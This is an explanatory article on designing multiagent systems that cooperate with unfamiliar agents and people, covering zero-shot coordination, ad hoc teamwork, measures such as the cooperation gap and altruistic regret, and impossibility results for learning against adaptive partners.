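# Building multiagent systems that cooperate with unfamiliar agents and people

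## Why systems must cooperate with agents their designers did not build

A multiagent system is a set of decision-makers, such as robots, vehicles or computer programs, that act in the same environment and affect one another's results. Usually, one group of engineers has written all the agents in a system, run them together, and adjusted them until they worked well with one another. Once in use, though, the agents meet others that the group did not build.

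Suppose three vehicles reach a junction without traffic lights at the same moment. One company built the first, a competitor built the second, and a person is driving the third. Nearly any order would work, such as clockwise, human first, or by time of arrival to the millisecond, as long as all three follow the same rule. But if each company has tested its vehicles only with one another, each may have a good rule that differs from the other's, in which case both companies' vehicles wait or both go.

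### A game with two workable answers

An *agent* is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions. Here, the agents are each vehicle's software and the driver. An agent's *policy* (or strategy) is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every history it may observe. A *payoff* is a number that measures how well things turned out for one agent. A *partner* is an agent that a system must work with but does not control.

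Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, use a game that keeps only the bare bones of the problem. Two agents each choose A or B, neither seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0 | 1 |

For the junction, read A as one order of passing and B as a slower one.

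The *best response* to a partner's policy is the policy that scores highest against it. Against a partner that always plays A, it is to play A; against one that always plays B, it is to play B. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Both agents playing A, written (A,A), is one, since whoever switches alone drops from 2 to 0. But (B,B) is one too. Whoever leaves it alone drops from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to move, although both would be better off at (A,A). (There is a third, in which each agent plays A a third of the time at random. It pays 2/3 on average, which is worse than either.)

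An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no other outcome makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. In this game, only (A,A) is Pareto efficient. A *Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for every player. In this game, that is also (A,A).

In a *repeated game*, the same agents play the same game for many rounds and see each other's past actions. This lets them learn, but they may still coordinate badly. For example, an agent that copies its partner's last action earns the most possible from the second round on against any partner that always plays the same action. When two such agents meet, their earnings depend on how they start. If both start with A, they earn 2 every round. If both start with B, they earn only 1 every round, even though each is best-responding to what it sees. If one starts with A and the other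 with B, both switch actions every round, so they never match and earn nothing.

More sophisticated learners would escape the endless swapping, and a little randomness is enough for that. However, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* that two agents can still converge to (B,B) even when each does about as well as the best fixed action in hindsight, a respectable standard for a learner. This standard measures how well each agent responds to its partner's behaviour, so meeting it does not ensure that the pair reaches the better outcome.

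### How training produces private conventions

The agents lack a shared *convention*, which is one of several workable ways to coordinate and succeeds only if the partners share it. Driving on the left is a convention. People often find one without discussion because they share background knowledge that suggests it. In a well-known example from the economist Thomas Schelling, two friends who lose each other in New York can each guess where the other will go and wait. Agents trained by different groups may share no such background.

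The usual way of training these systems makes it harder for them to cooperate with unfamiliar agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error to collect more payoff, and in *self-play* it does so with copies of itself as the other players. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In two-player games of this kind, all optimal policies are interchangeable, so it hardly matters which one training finds. It matters a lot in cooperative tasks. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from the same run avoid each other, but robots from two different runs crash half the time.

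Agents can score far lower with partners they were not trained with than with their training partners. Testing them with unfamiliar partners is called *cross-play*. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured the gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from the others. They trained twelve agents with one leading method, varying only the network's architecture and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 with the partner from their own training run and 2.52 with a partner from another run. They had invented codes that partners from other runs misread. For example, one agent would hint a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

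That collapse depends on the training method. When Hu and colleagues used a variant that also trained the agents to predict which cards were playable, the cross-play score rose to 17.65, while the self-play score barely moved, from 23.97 to 24.09. A developer who looked only at self-play scores would have had almost no way to tell the two methods apart, even though one of them produces agents that are useless with unfamiliar partners. These twelve agents came from the same laboratory and nearly the same code, and Hu and colleagues reason that agents that fail even with such similar partners are unlikely to cooperate with agents from a different process, let alone with people.

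### The aim

Loftin and colleagues say in their 2023 paper that a deployed system should instead cooperate with other agents, including people, nearly as effectively as those agents cooperate with one another.

Systems must cooperate with agents their designers did not build because they cannot avoid meeting them. A fleet of autonomous vehicles, for example, shares the road with other companies' AI systems and possibly with people. Similarly, a purchasing agent that runs on one developer's language model may have to deal with a seller's agent that runs on another's. Designers cannot easily find out in advance what these partners will do. Loftin and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that companies do not have access to each other's source code, and that asking people to describe their preferences and future behaviour in advance may be hopeless. There is also often little or no earlier data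 about the partners.

The standard is relative to how well the locals do with each other. If every driver in a town has settled on B, they earn 1 per round among themselves, and a newcomer that earns 1 with them meets the standard, even though the table contains a 2. It doesn't have to change the town's convention. The standard is also stricter than safety. A vehicle that stops at each junction until everybody else has gone will rarely hit anything, but it fails the standard because the locals get through much faster with each other than with it.

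A relative standard needs a reference group, the *target population*, which is the set of partners, with their frequencies, that the system is required to cooperate with. When designers have little data about these partners, they have to make assumptions, which can easily be too strong. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) reports that most work assumes partners either behave in a fixed way or learn by a very specific process. Real partners adapt, and designers aren't told how. Designers still have to assume something, because the same paper proves that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner. Loftin and his co-authors therefore look for assumptions between these extremes, and their model describes partners who learn sensibly and cooperate well with one another.

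### Two lines of research

Researchers studied unfamiliar partners years before anyone described the aim in those words. In *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, Bowling and McCracken (2005) observed that existing techniques for coordinating a team all assumed that someone had developed the team as a whole. They dropped that assumption and studied a single agent that joins an unknown team of robot soccer players, whose members have their own skills, models and coordination mechanisms. They tried an adaptive and a predictive technique for this agent and reported some encouraging success.

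In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed this as a challenge for the whole field. The problem, now known as *ad hoc teamwork*, is to design an agent that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. Their examples are rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake from different parts of the world, and an e-commerce agent that has to work with old programs nobody can change. They expected the second situation to become common as agents outlived their developers' ability to change them, and compared it to the Y2K panic, when companies called COBOL programmers out of retirement. To compare two candidate agents, they proposed drawing a team that already performs acceptably, replacing a randomly chosen member with each candidate in turn, and seeing which candidate does better over many draws.

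Ad hoc teamwork assumes some things about what teammates can do and what they want, but nothing about how they were made. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three defining conditions: the newcomer has not been able to coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change how they work, and their individual objectives do not conflict with the common task.

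The other line began with Hu and colleagues, who posed the problem of *zero-shot coordination*, which means training agents separately so that they coordinate well when they first meet. They imagine several designers building agents independently, and their example is vehicles from different firms that meet in novel traffic situations every day. The designers cannot compare their finished policies, but they can agree beforehand on a learning method. The problem is then which method they should all adopt, and an agent only has to coordinate with others trained in a similar way.

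An agent's best choice can depend on how its partner was trained. Hu and colleagues describe a game with ten levers, in which two players get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine indistinguishable levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. A partner trained by self-play has settled on one of the nine, so, as Treutlein and colleagues explain, the best an ad hoc agent can do is pick among the nine at random, for an expected reward of about 0.11. If the partner was trained for zero-shot coordination, both players should pull the tenth lever and get 0.9. If the partners are swapped, each agent does worse than it could have. The agent that pulls the tenth lever gets nothing with a self-play partner, which never pulls it. A designer therefore has to know, or guess, what kind of partner the agent will meet.

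The original set-up assumes that rival firms all train by the same method, which may be unrealistic. Treutlein and colleagues criticise this set-up, showing that an optimal method for it still has to break some ties arbitrarily. This works only if everyone uses the same tie-breaking rule, which is the sort of private arrangement the research was meant to avoid. They suggest letting the designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds. That seems much closer to the real relationship between two car companies, though it is also much harder to express mathematically.

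Researchers have not settled the boundary between the two lines of work. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards, whereas zero-shot researchers emphasize how the partners were trained. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues reviewed both lines in *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) and found successes in some task scenarios but a poor match with most real-world applications.

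### Four sources of failure

When cooperation with an outsider fails, the low score alone does not tell the designer why, and the remedies differ.

**Mismatch** occurs when both sides are able and willing to cooperate but follow different conventions, as with the swerving robots and the Hanabi agents. Its symptom is a high score in self-play and a low score in cross-play.

**Incapacity** means that a partner cannot do its share, whatever convention it follows. Stone and colleagues exclude such partners from their challenge by admitting only teammates that belong to at least one team that reaches a minimum score. Weaker partners can still be worth working with. Stone and colleagues describe a game with three slot machines in which an expert and a novice take turns. The novice cannot use the best machine and does not know what the other two pay. Since the expert cannot reprogram the novice,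 it must choose between taking the best machine every time and sometimes giving up a little payoff to show the novice which of the other two is better.

**Conflicting goals** are a different matter, and the standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent either cooperates (C) or defects (D). The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the partner's:

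| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises an agent's payoff by one, whatever its partner does. So (D,D) is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, although both agents would prefer (C,C). The two agents can understand each other perfectly and still both defect. Milder conflicts are more common. At the junction, all three vehicles benefit from having a crossing order, but each benefits most from going first.

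**Malice** means that the partner sets out to do harm, even at its own expense. In the A/B game, a partner that mismatches on purpose also earns 0, so it cannot be after the payoffs in the table. Loftin and his co-authors worry about this in the 2024 paper. Members of a population might recognise each other by a handshake, which is an agreed opening sequence of moves, but they would still have to guard against "imposters" who complete the handshake and then depart from the agreed play.

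An agent that has played A three times and seen its partner play B each time could be facing a partner that follows a B convention, cannot play A, prefers B, or is malicious. In a repeated game, the agent can try B for a round. The first three kinds of partner will also play B. The difference between a convention and an inability to play A hardly matters here, but a partner that merely prefers B may learn that refusing to switch gets it what it wants. A malicious partner that anticipates the change will switch to A. Vehicles that meet only once at a junction cannot experiment this way, so their policies must include whatever they need to know about strangers before they arrive.

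## Specifying the partners and the level of cooperation required

Testing whether a system's agents cooperate with outsiders "nearly as effectively" as with one another requires specifying which outsiders to test with, how to score cooperation, and how large a gap in scores is acceptable. Two developers with the same aim can specify these details differently and therefore choose different systems.

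### The cooperation gap

The *cooperation gap* for one partner is the average score that other members of the target population reach with that partner, minus the score the system reaches with the same partner. The other members are drawn at random, in proportion to their frequencies. The mean gap is the average over all partners, again weighted by frequency.

A gap is negative when the system does better with a partner than the locals do. Averaging can let a negative gap with one partner offset a positive gap with another, so a requirement should specify whether negative gaps count as zero.

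*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding benchmark. It defines *cooperative regret* as the score a partner would reach with its best response, minus the score it reaches with the agent. In one example, two agents each fetch one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they choose different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. No policy has zero regret with both, because the choice that succeeds with one partner fails with the other.

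The cooperation gap gives a different result in this example. Suppose the population consists of these two partners in equal numbers. Each meets its own kind half the time, so the locals succeed in half of their meetings. A newcomer that picks an object at random also succeeds half the time with each partner. Its cooperation gap is zero because it does as well as the locals. Its cooperative regret is still 0.5 with each partner, because regret compares it with the best response, which it can't reliably choose without knowing whom it has met.

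The choice of benchmark doesn't affect how systems rank by their average. Neither benchmark depends on the system, so the system with the smallest mean gap is also the one with the highest mean score, as Wang and colleagues note for their regret measure. But the choice does affect whether a system passes and which partner it does worst with.

### Average partner, worst partner or a share of partners

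Here is an invented example. A population has three equally common partners, and any two of them score 0.80 together. A developer has to choose between two systems:

| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Mean gap | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A's score** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **System B's score** | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

System A does better on average, but system B does better with the worst partner. The average also depends on how common each partner is. System A's mean gap is 0.30 times the third partner's share of meetings, so system B does better on average too once that share exceeds 40%.

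A developer can also require a small gap with a stated share of partners. If the gap must be at most 0.15 with nine partners in ten, system B passes and system A fails. If it must be at most 0.05 with six in ten, A passes and B fails. This lets a developer exclude a few hopeless partners, but it doesn't limit how badly the system treats them unless a second, looser limit covers everyone.

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, distinguish two ways to measure a system's worst case. One is its lowest score with any partner, which they recommend when falling below some level is unacceptable, as with casualties in surgery. The other is its largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best score anyone could reach with the same partner. If one partner ruins the task whatever anybody does, every system has the same lowest score, so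 that measure can't be used to compare them. Regret with such a partner is zero for every system, so the partner doesn't affect a comparison based on largest regret.

They also trained one policy for each criterion on a three-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 4 points each per round, mutual defection paid 1, and a defector facing a cooperator took 5 and left it nothing. The training partners were nine simple strategies, such as always cooperating, always defecting, and *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Each policy came out best by its own criterion:

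| Policy trained for | Average score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High average** | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| **High lowest score** | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| **Low largest regret** | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

The policy in the middle row mostly defects. Its worst partner always defects, and three rounds of mutual defection give each player exactly 3. Its regret is 9, because two copies of such a policy earn 3 each instead of 12 when they defect throughout. This policy is hard to call cooperative, though it correctly solves the problem its designers posed.

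The order changed when Villin and colleagues tested the policies with 512 new partners that resembled the training ones. The policy trained for a high lowest score now had the best average as well, 8.34 against 8.07 for the policy trained for a high average. So a developer who requires a good average may still benefit from training against the worst partners. Villin and colleagues also warn that a guaranteed score with the worst training partner doesn't guarantee a higher average in use, because the real partners might all resemble the worst one. A developer who sets a requirement for the average therefore needs some evidence of how often each kind of partner will appear.

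### Whose payoff, and over how long

When everybody receives the same payoff, it doesn't matter whose payoff the gap uses. It does matter in the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, where mutual cooperation pays 2 each. A system that defects against a cooperator earns 3 and leaves its partner 0, so it does better than a mutual cooperator by its own payoff but fails completely by its partner's. The problem is visible in the joint payoff here, which falls from 4 to 3, but a joint payoff can be high even when one side gets everything.

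If the requirement counts only the partner's payoff, a system that always cooperates passes with every partner, including one that always defects and leaves the system with nothing. A developer whose customers own the system will probably want the requirement to limit each side's loss.

The payoffs must also measure what the parties care about. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player adds w times the other's payoff to its own. With the payoffs above, a player then values mutual cooperation at 2 + 2w and defecting against a cooperator at 3. If w is above one half for both players, each prefers mutual cooperation to defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. A table of delays or profits may therefore show a conflict where the people involved see none, or leave out one that they do see.

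The level of cooperation a system can reach also depends on how long it interacts with its partners. In another invented example, the locals average 0.80 per round, and a system scores nothing for 20 rounds while it learns their convention, then matches them. Its average falls short of theirs by 0.016 over 1,000 rounds, by 0.16 over 100 rounds, and by the full 0.80 at a single meeting. A purchasing agent that deals with the same supplier every day has time to learn this way, but a vehicle at a junction does not.

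Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, objected that earlier standards for learning agents applied only in the limit, not over any finite period. Their own criteria require good average payoffs within a number of rounds that grows only moderately as the criteria get stricter. Loftin and colleagues instead fix the number of rounds in advance, which works better as a requirement because a tester can run that many.

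### Partners who learn and cooperate well

Researchers can compute the cooperation gap for any population, but to prove anything about a system, they need to assume something about how the population's members behave. Loftin and colleagues assume that each member is a sensible learner and that any two members cooperate well. They call a population with both properties socially intelligent, but they do not claim to capture what psychologists mean by the phrase.

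Their 2024 model has two agents play a repeated game with payoffs between 0 and 1. Each agent has a private *type*, which determines its payoffs and which its partner cannot see. One employee may value directness and another tact, for instance. The definitions use three numbers:

- The failure probability, δ, is how often an agent may miss the standard.
- The tolerance, ε, is how much payoff per round it may lose and still meet the standard.
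- The horizon, T, is the number of rounds.

An agent's *external regret* is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action, assuming the partner's actions stayed the same. In the A/B game with its payoffs halved, matching on A yields 1 and matching on B yields 0.5. If a partner plays A in 60 of 100 rounds and B in the other 40, always playing A would earn 60 and always playing B would earn 20. An agent that earned 53 therefore has an external regret of 7, or 0.07 per round.

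An agent is *consistent* if its external regret over T rounds is at most ε per round with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever its type and whatever its partner does. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and T = 100, its regret must be at most 0.1 per round in at least 95% of 100-round interactions. This requirement is strict because it covers partners who change their behaviour specifically to make the agent do badly.

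Loftin and colleagues think it unlikely that most real agents, including people, learn this way. Their 2023 paper therefore offers a weaker version, in which an agent only has to do nearly as well as *fictitious play*, a rule that chooses the best response each round to how often the partner has played each action so far. If a partner changes its behaviour in ways that would make fictitious play choose badly, the agent may choose badly too.

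Two agents are *compatible* if, for every combination of their types, with probability at least 1 − δ, each agent's average payoff over T rounds is at most ε below its payoff in some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, the same one for both. In the halved A/B game, the only such equilibrium pays each agent 1. With the numbers above, each must average at least 0.9, so a pair that mismatches at first has about ten rounds to start matching.

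A requirement should specify a small shortfall for "both" agents, as the 2024 definition does. The 2023 definition uses "either", which could mean that a small shortfall for one agent is enough.

A *socially intelligent population* is one whose members are each consistent and are all compatible with one another. Neither property is enough alone. Learners that are only consistent can settle on a poor outcome, as in the earlier A/B example, and records of their play may then contain no example of a better one. Such learners also have no reason to reveal their types. Members that are only compatible may cooperate well with each other but punish an outsider forever for one wrong move. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) note in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* that an outsider would then have to imitate a member perfectly.

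The definitions specify what partners achieve but not how. For example, partners could follow an agreed convention and fall back on a consistent learning rule if one of them departs from it.

### Altruistic regret

Loftin and colleagues judge the system itself by its *altruistic regret*, which is the partner's payoff in the Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium that pays it least, minus what the partner actually earned. The objective is to make this regret small on average over partners and types.

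They say they count the partner's payoff because they expect that, in practical cooperation tasks, an outcome with low regret for the partner will also have low regret for the system. They do not prove this, and it does not hold in the prisoner's dilemma. A system that cooperates with a constant defector has negative altruistic regret, because the partner earns 3 when its benchmark is 1, but the system itself earns nothing.

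A later example supports this choice better. Çelikok and colleagues imagine Alice, who leads a software team and spends weeks teaching an AI assistant how she wants it to treat her colleagues. The assistant keeps sending terse updates and assigning work to people who have said they cannot take it. The colleagues stop telling it about their constraints, it never asks, and Alice eventually stops using it. Partners who do badly can withhold information or leave, and the system cannot do well with them once they have left.

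This is also why the system's own preferences still matter, although they do not appear in the formula. Members of the population expect each other to signal their types. If the system sends the wrong signal, its partner may switch to a safe strategy that is bad for both.

### Where these standards set a low bar

In the town that settled on B, a newcomer that earns 1 per round like everyone else has no cooperation gap. The cooperation gap is therefore a poor standard for a system that works with the same person for a year and could have helped both of them reach A. Compatibility would exclude this town from the model because (B,B) is not a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, and the newcomer's altruistic regret would be 1 per round. A developer can get a similar effect by adding an absolute minimum to the relative standard.

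Altruistic regret has a low bar of its own, because it uses the efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner. Powers and Shoham discuss the game of Chicken:

| | Partner dares | Partner yields |
|---|---|---|
| **System dares** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **System yields** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

The equilibrium in which the system dares and the partner yields is Pareto-optimal and gives the partner 1, its lowest payoff in any Pareto-optimal equilibrium. A system that always dares therefore has no altruistic regret once its partner has learned to yield. But if the locals take turns, each averages 2.5, so the partner loses 1.5 per round by meeting the system instead of another local. In this case, the cooperation gap, measured on the partner's payoff, detects bullying that altruistic regret misses.

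The definition of "Pareto-optimal" weakens the standard further. Loftin and colleagues rule out an equilibrium only if another one is better for both players. Suppose one equilibrium gives the system and the partner 2 each, and another gives the system 2 and the partner 1. Both count as Pareto-optimal, so the partner's benchmark is 1. The standard doesn't require the system to double the partner's payoff, even though it could do so without reducing its own. Powers and Shoham, whose compatibility criterion was the model for this one, rule out the second equilibrium because it is worse for the partner and no better for the system.

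The prisoner's dilemma is the hardest case. Its only equilibrium in a single round is mutual defection, which gives each side a payoff of 1, so 1 is the benchmark for both compatibility and altruistic regret. If the agents play only this game, a population that always defects meets the definition of social intelligence.

A population that plays tit-for-tat is not consistent, although its members earn 2 per round. Over 100 rounds, each earns 200, but always defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 300, so each has an external regret of 100. Nobody could have earned those 300 points, because a tit-for-tat partner would have retaliated from the second round, leaving the defector with 3 + 99 = 102. External regret holds the partner's actions fixed, but in a small group, those actions depend on one's own. Powers and Shoham made this objection in 2004, pointing out that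 a strategy that is consistent against everybody has to defect every time, even against tit-for-tat.

Their remedy was to require a near-best response only against a chosen class of opponents and a safe minimum against the rest. Loftin and colleagues reply that such a class would generally leave out the partners they care about, which are other adaptive agents, including copies of the agent itself. Loftin and colleagues define cooperation through equilibria of the single round so that it never conflicts with consistency. That makes sense for tasks like the A/B game, where the good outcome is already an equilibrium. For a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation gap is the better standard. An agent that always defects in a tit-for-tat population earns 1.02 per round instead of 2, and its partners earn 0.99.

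### What the requirement has to record

A gap of 0.1 measured among drivers who can signal and have plenty of time may not predict the gap among drivers who can't signal and have little time. Stone and colleagues sort the relevant conditions into features of the task, the team and the teammates. For the task, a developer should record the goal, how long it lasts, whether the agents take turns, and how closely they must coordinate. Two robots that can divide a warehouse and work separately need much less coordination than two that carry the same shelf.

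The record should give the number of agents on the team, whether that number can change during the task, and how many of them belong to the system. It should also specify what each agent can observe, since an agent that can't see its partner's last move can't use a convention that depends on it.

The specification needs to cover how the agents communicate as well as whether they can. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish protocols that everyone knows beforehand, such as the permitted hints in Hanabi, from protocols the agent has to learn during the task. Drivers use both kinds. An indicator has a fixed meaning, but a driver may have to learn what a flash of the headlights means, because it can be "go ahead" or "I'm coming through" depending on the place.

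The record should list what the partners can do, what they know, whether they learn, and whether they have goals of their own. It should also give their minimum competence as a number. Stone and colleagues require that a partner belong to an adequate team. Wang and colleagues instead test whether it reaches a minimum score with its best response, which may be an ideal teammate that nobody has built. This test accepts partners that no existing team could use. It can also miss a weakness, because a partner may be competent from the usual starting point but perform very badly in situations that only a newcomer brings about.

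A developer who cannot list the possible partners can instead specify limits on them. Stone and colleagues give the example of assuming only that no teammate moves faster than 2 metres per second. Because such limits don't specify how common each kind of partner is, they can support a requirement about the worst partner but not about the average one.

Here is an invented requirement for a vehicle fleet: "This requirement covers junctions without lights where two to four vehicles meet, one of them ours, and indicators are the only signals. For at least 95% of the city's licensed drivers, the average delay when first meeting our vehicle must be at most one second longer than the average delay when local drivers meet only each other. The same limit applies to our vehicle's own delay. No driver's average delay may exceed that local average by more than five seconds." Testers would still have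 to estimate these figures from a sample of drivers, but they would all be estimating the same quantities.

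## What no learning algorithm can guarantee

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee, in general, that it will learn to cooperate with every partner that is willing to cooperate, even when the partner eventually forgives every mistake. A developer therefore cannot offer this simpler guarantee in place of a requirement like the one for the vehicle fleet, which obliges the developer to find out about particular partners.

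### Partners who never forgive

They begin with a repeated game in which the learner has two actions and the partner has three. The numbers are the learner's payoffs:

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays A** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Learner plays B** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays X as long as the learner plays A, but switches to Z forever if the learner ever plays B. Another plays Y as long as the learner plays B, but switches to Z forever if the learner ever plays A. Game theorists call this kind of strategy a *grim trigger*.

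A learner that knows which of the two partners it has met earns 2 every round. One that doesn't know must still choose a first action, and the wrong choice limits its long-run average to at most 1. If it plays A first with probability p, its expected long-run average is at most 1 + p with the partner that wants A and at most 2 − p with the partner that wants B. Raising p increases the first bound but lowers the second, so the most it can guarantee with both partners is 3/2, by choosing A or B with equal probability. Learning can't improve this guarantee, because the learner identifies its partner only after the first action, when it can no longer use the information.

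External regret barely reflects this loss. Suppose the learner plays A for 100 rounds with the partner that wants B. It earns 0 in one round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 99. Always playing B against the same 100 partner actions would have earned 101, so the learner's external regret is only 0.02 per round. But if the learner had played B from the start, the partner would have kept playing Y, and the learner would have earned 200.

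Loftin and Oliehoek therefore use *adaptive regret*. They take a fixed list of options and ask what long-run average the best of them would have earned if the learner had followed it from the first round, with the partner reacting to that option. Adaptive regret is this average minus the learner's actual one. Here it is 1 per round. (Other researchers use the same term for the largest external regret over any stretch of rounds, as Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) note in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*.)

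Each option in Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem is to play one fixed action in every round, which is a modest benchmark. A simpler argument shows that no learner can guarantee matching a benchmark that could change its action every round. Liu and colleagues describe a game in which the learner guesses which side of a coin the other player will show. If that player always shows the side the learner is less likely to guess, the learner is wrong at least half the time, whereas some sequence of guesses would have been right every time.

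Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, had already considered what the partner would have done if the learner had acted differently. They called their version of this comparison, over a fixed number of rounds, *policy regret*. They noted that a learner can achieve low external regret by provoking its partner. Suppose one action always makes the partner respond so that every action earns nothing in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating that action has almost no external regret, because no other action would have earned more in those rounds. They also gave a grim trigger strategy that works against any learner. If the learner opens with its most likely first action, the partner makes every action earn nothing in all later rounds. Otherwise, every action earns the maximum in those rounds. With two actions, the learner's expected loss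 is about half of the available reward or more.

### Partners who forgive eventually

A partner that never forgives arguably isn't willing to cooperate in any useful sense. Loftin and Oliehoek partly agree, although they think a real partner might well retreat to a safe action if the learner's early behaviour surprised it. They therefore look for a condition that excludes grim triggers and ask whether learning then becomes possible.

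A partner is *flexible* if the learner can measure each option's long-run payoff in a trial whose length doesn't depend on what happened before. Formally, the expected error of a trial lasting s rounds must be at most c/sʳ after every history, where c and r are constants and r is greater than 1/4. Algorithms with no adaptive regret against flexible partners exist.

This condition excludes grim triggers, but it also excludes fictitious play, in which a player best-responds to how often the other player has taken each action. In the A/B game, matching on A earns 2 and matching on B earns 1. Suppose the learner has played B for 100 rounds and now tries A. Its partner, using fictitious play, keeps playing B until twice the number of As exceeds the number of Bs, which takes more than 50 rounds of A. A 50-round trial therefore earns nothing and makes A look worthless, although staying with A would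 have earned 2 per round in the long run. After 1,000 rounds of B, the trial must last more than 500 rounds, so no fixed trial length is enough for every history.

Lengthening the trials over time helps only a little. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, designed an algorithm called "follow or explore", which hands control to one option for increasingly long periods. According to Loftin and Oliehoek, its guarantee holds only if the necessary trial length grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. The fourth root of 10,000 is 10, but after 10,000 rounds, a trial with a fictitious-play partner may need to last more than 5,000 rounds.

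They therefore weaken the condition to require only that a partner be *open-ended*, meaning that committing to an option for good leads to the same long-run average payoff whatever happened earlier, with no limit on how long the partner takes to adjust. Every flexible partner is open-ended. Fictitious play is too, at least in fully cooperative games where the options are fixed actions, because the early rounds become an ever smaller share of the record. In the A/B game, committing to A always leads to a long-run average of 2 per round, and committing to B leads to 1.

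### Why forgiveness is not enough

The theorem uses a game in which each player chooses one of N actions, and the learner earns 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't. The learner knows these payoffs. The designer picks a learning algorithm, and Loftin and Oliehoek then construct an open-ended partner that defeats it. They start from a partner that plays at random. Against this partner, every action earns 1/N on average, so the learner gets no information about which action to choose.

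Suppose N = 10 and the algorithm always eventually settles on one action. Against the random partner, it has almost certainly settled by some round, say round 5,000. At least one of the ten actions, say action 7, is its final choice no more than a tenth of the time. The new partner plays at random until round 5,000, then plays 7 whenever the learner has just played 7 and otherwise continues at random. Committing to 7 would earn 1 per round in the long run. But the learner sees only random play before it settles, so it usually settles on another action and earns 0.1 per round. Its overall average is at most about 0.2, so its adaptive regret is at least about 0.8.

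This partner happens to be flexible, since after round 5,000 it responds within one round. The learner lost because it stopped testing.

An algorithm that never stops testing has the opposite problem. Someone who knows the algorithm can work out how long the learner will almost certainly take to abandon each new action. The new partner plays at random for that long and joins the learner only if it is still playing that action afterwards. The learner would earn 1 per round by sticking with any action, but it leaves each one too early and earns about 0.1, so its regret is about 0.9. Loftin and Oliehoek lengthen the waits as the game goes on, so that the learner is unlikely ever to outlast one. This also defeats follow or explore, because the partner's waits remain longer than that algorithm's periods even as those periods grow.

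A learner could also toss a coin at the start to decide whether to settle or explore forever. Let γ be the probability that it never settles against the random partner, and let x = (N − 2)/N − δ, where δ is an arbitrarily small positive number. The partner designed for settlers causes a regret of at least x − γ, and the one designed for explorers causes at least γx. The learner's best hedge makes these equal, at γ = x/(1 + x), which still leaves a regret of x²/(1 + x). Loftin and Oliehoek simplify this to a slightly weaker bound:

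adaptive regret ≥ ½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

This is about 0.06 out of a possible 1 for three actions, 0.32 for ten, and 0.48 for a hundred, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of actions grows. It is zero for two actions, so the theorem establishes nothing about forgiving partners in a game as small as the A/B game.

The same bound applies under Loftin and Oliehoek's more lenient measure, which compares the learner with what an option would still earn after the worst possible opening. This measure doesn't penalize the learner for setting off a grim trigger, but it doesn't help with an open-ended partner, whose long-run response doesn't depend on the opening.

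The general theorem may need a partner that no computer could implement. To know how long to wait, the partner has to simulate the learner until the chance that it has moved on is high enough. This simulation ends if the learner always moves on eventually. But if the learner may have decided at random to stay for good, the chance may never get high enough, and the simulation could run forever. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could guarantee zero adaptive regret against every computable open-ended partner. This gap offers designers little hope, though, because they report that most published algorithms either settle or explore forever, and computable partners defeat both kinds.

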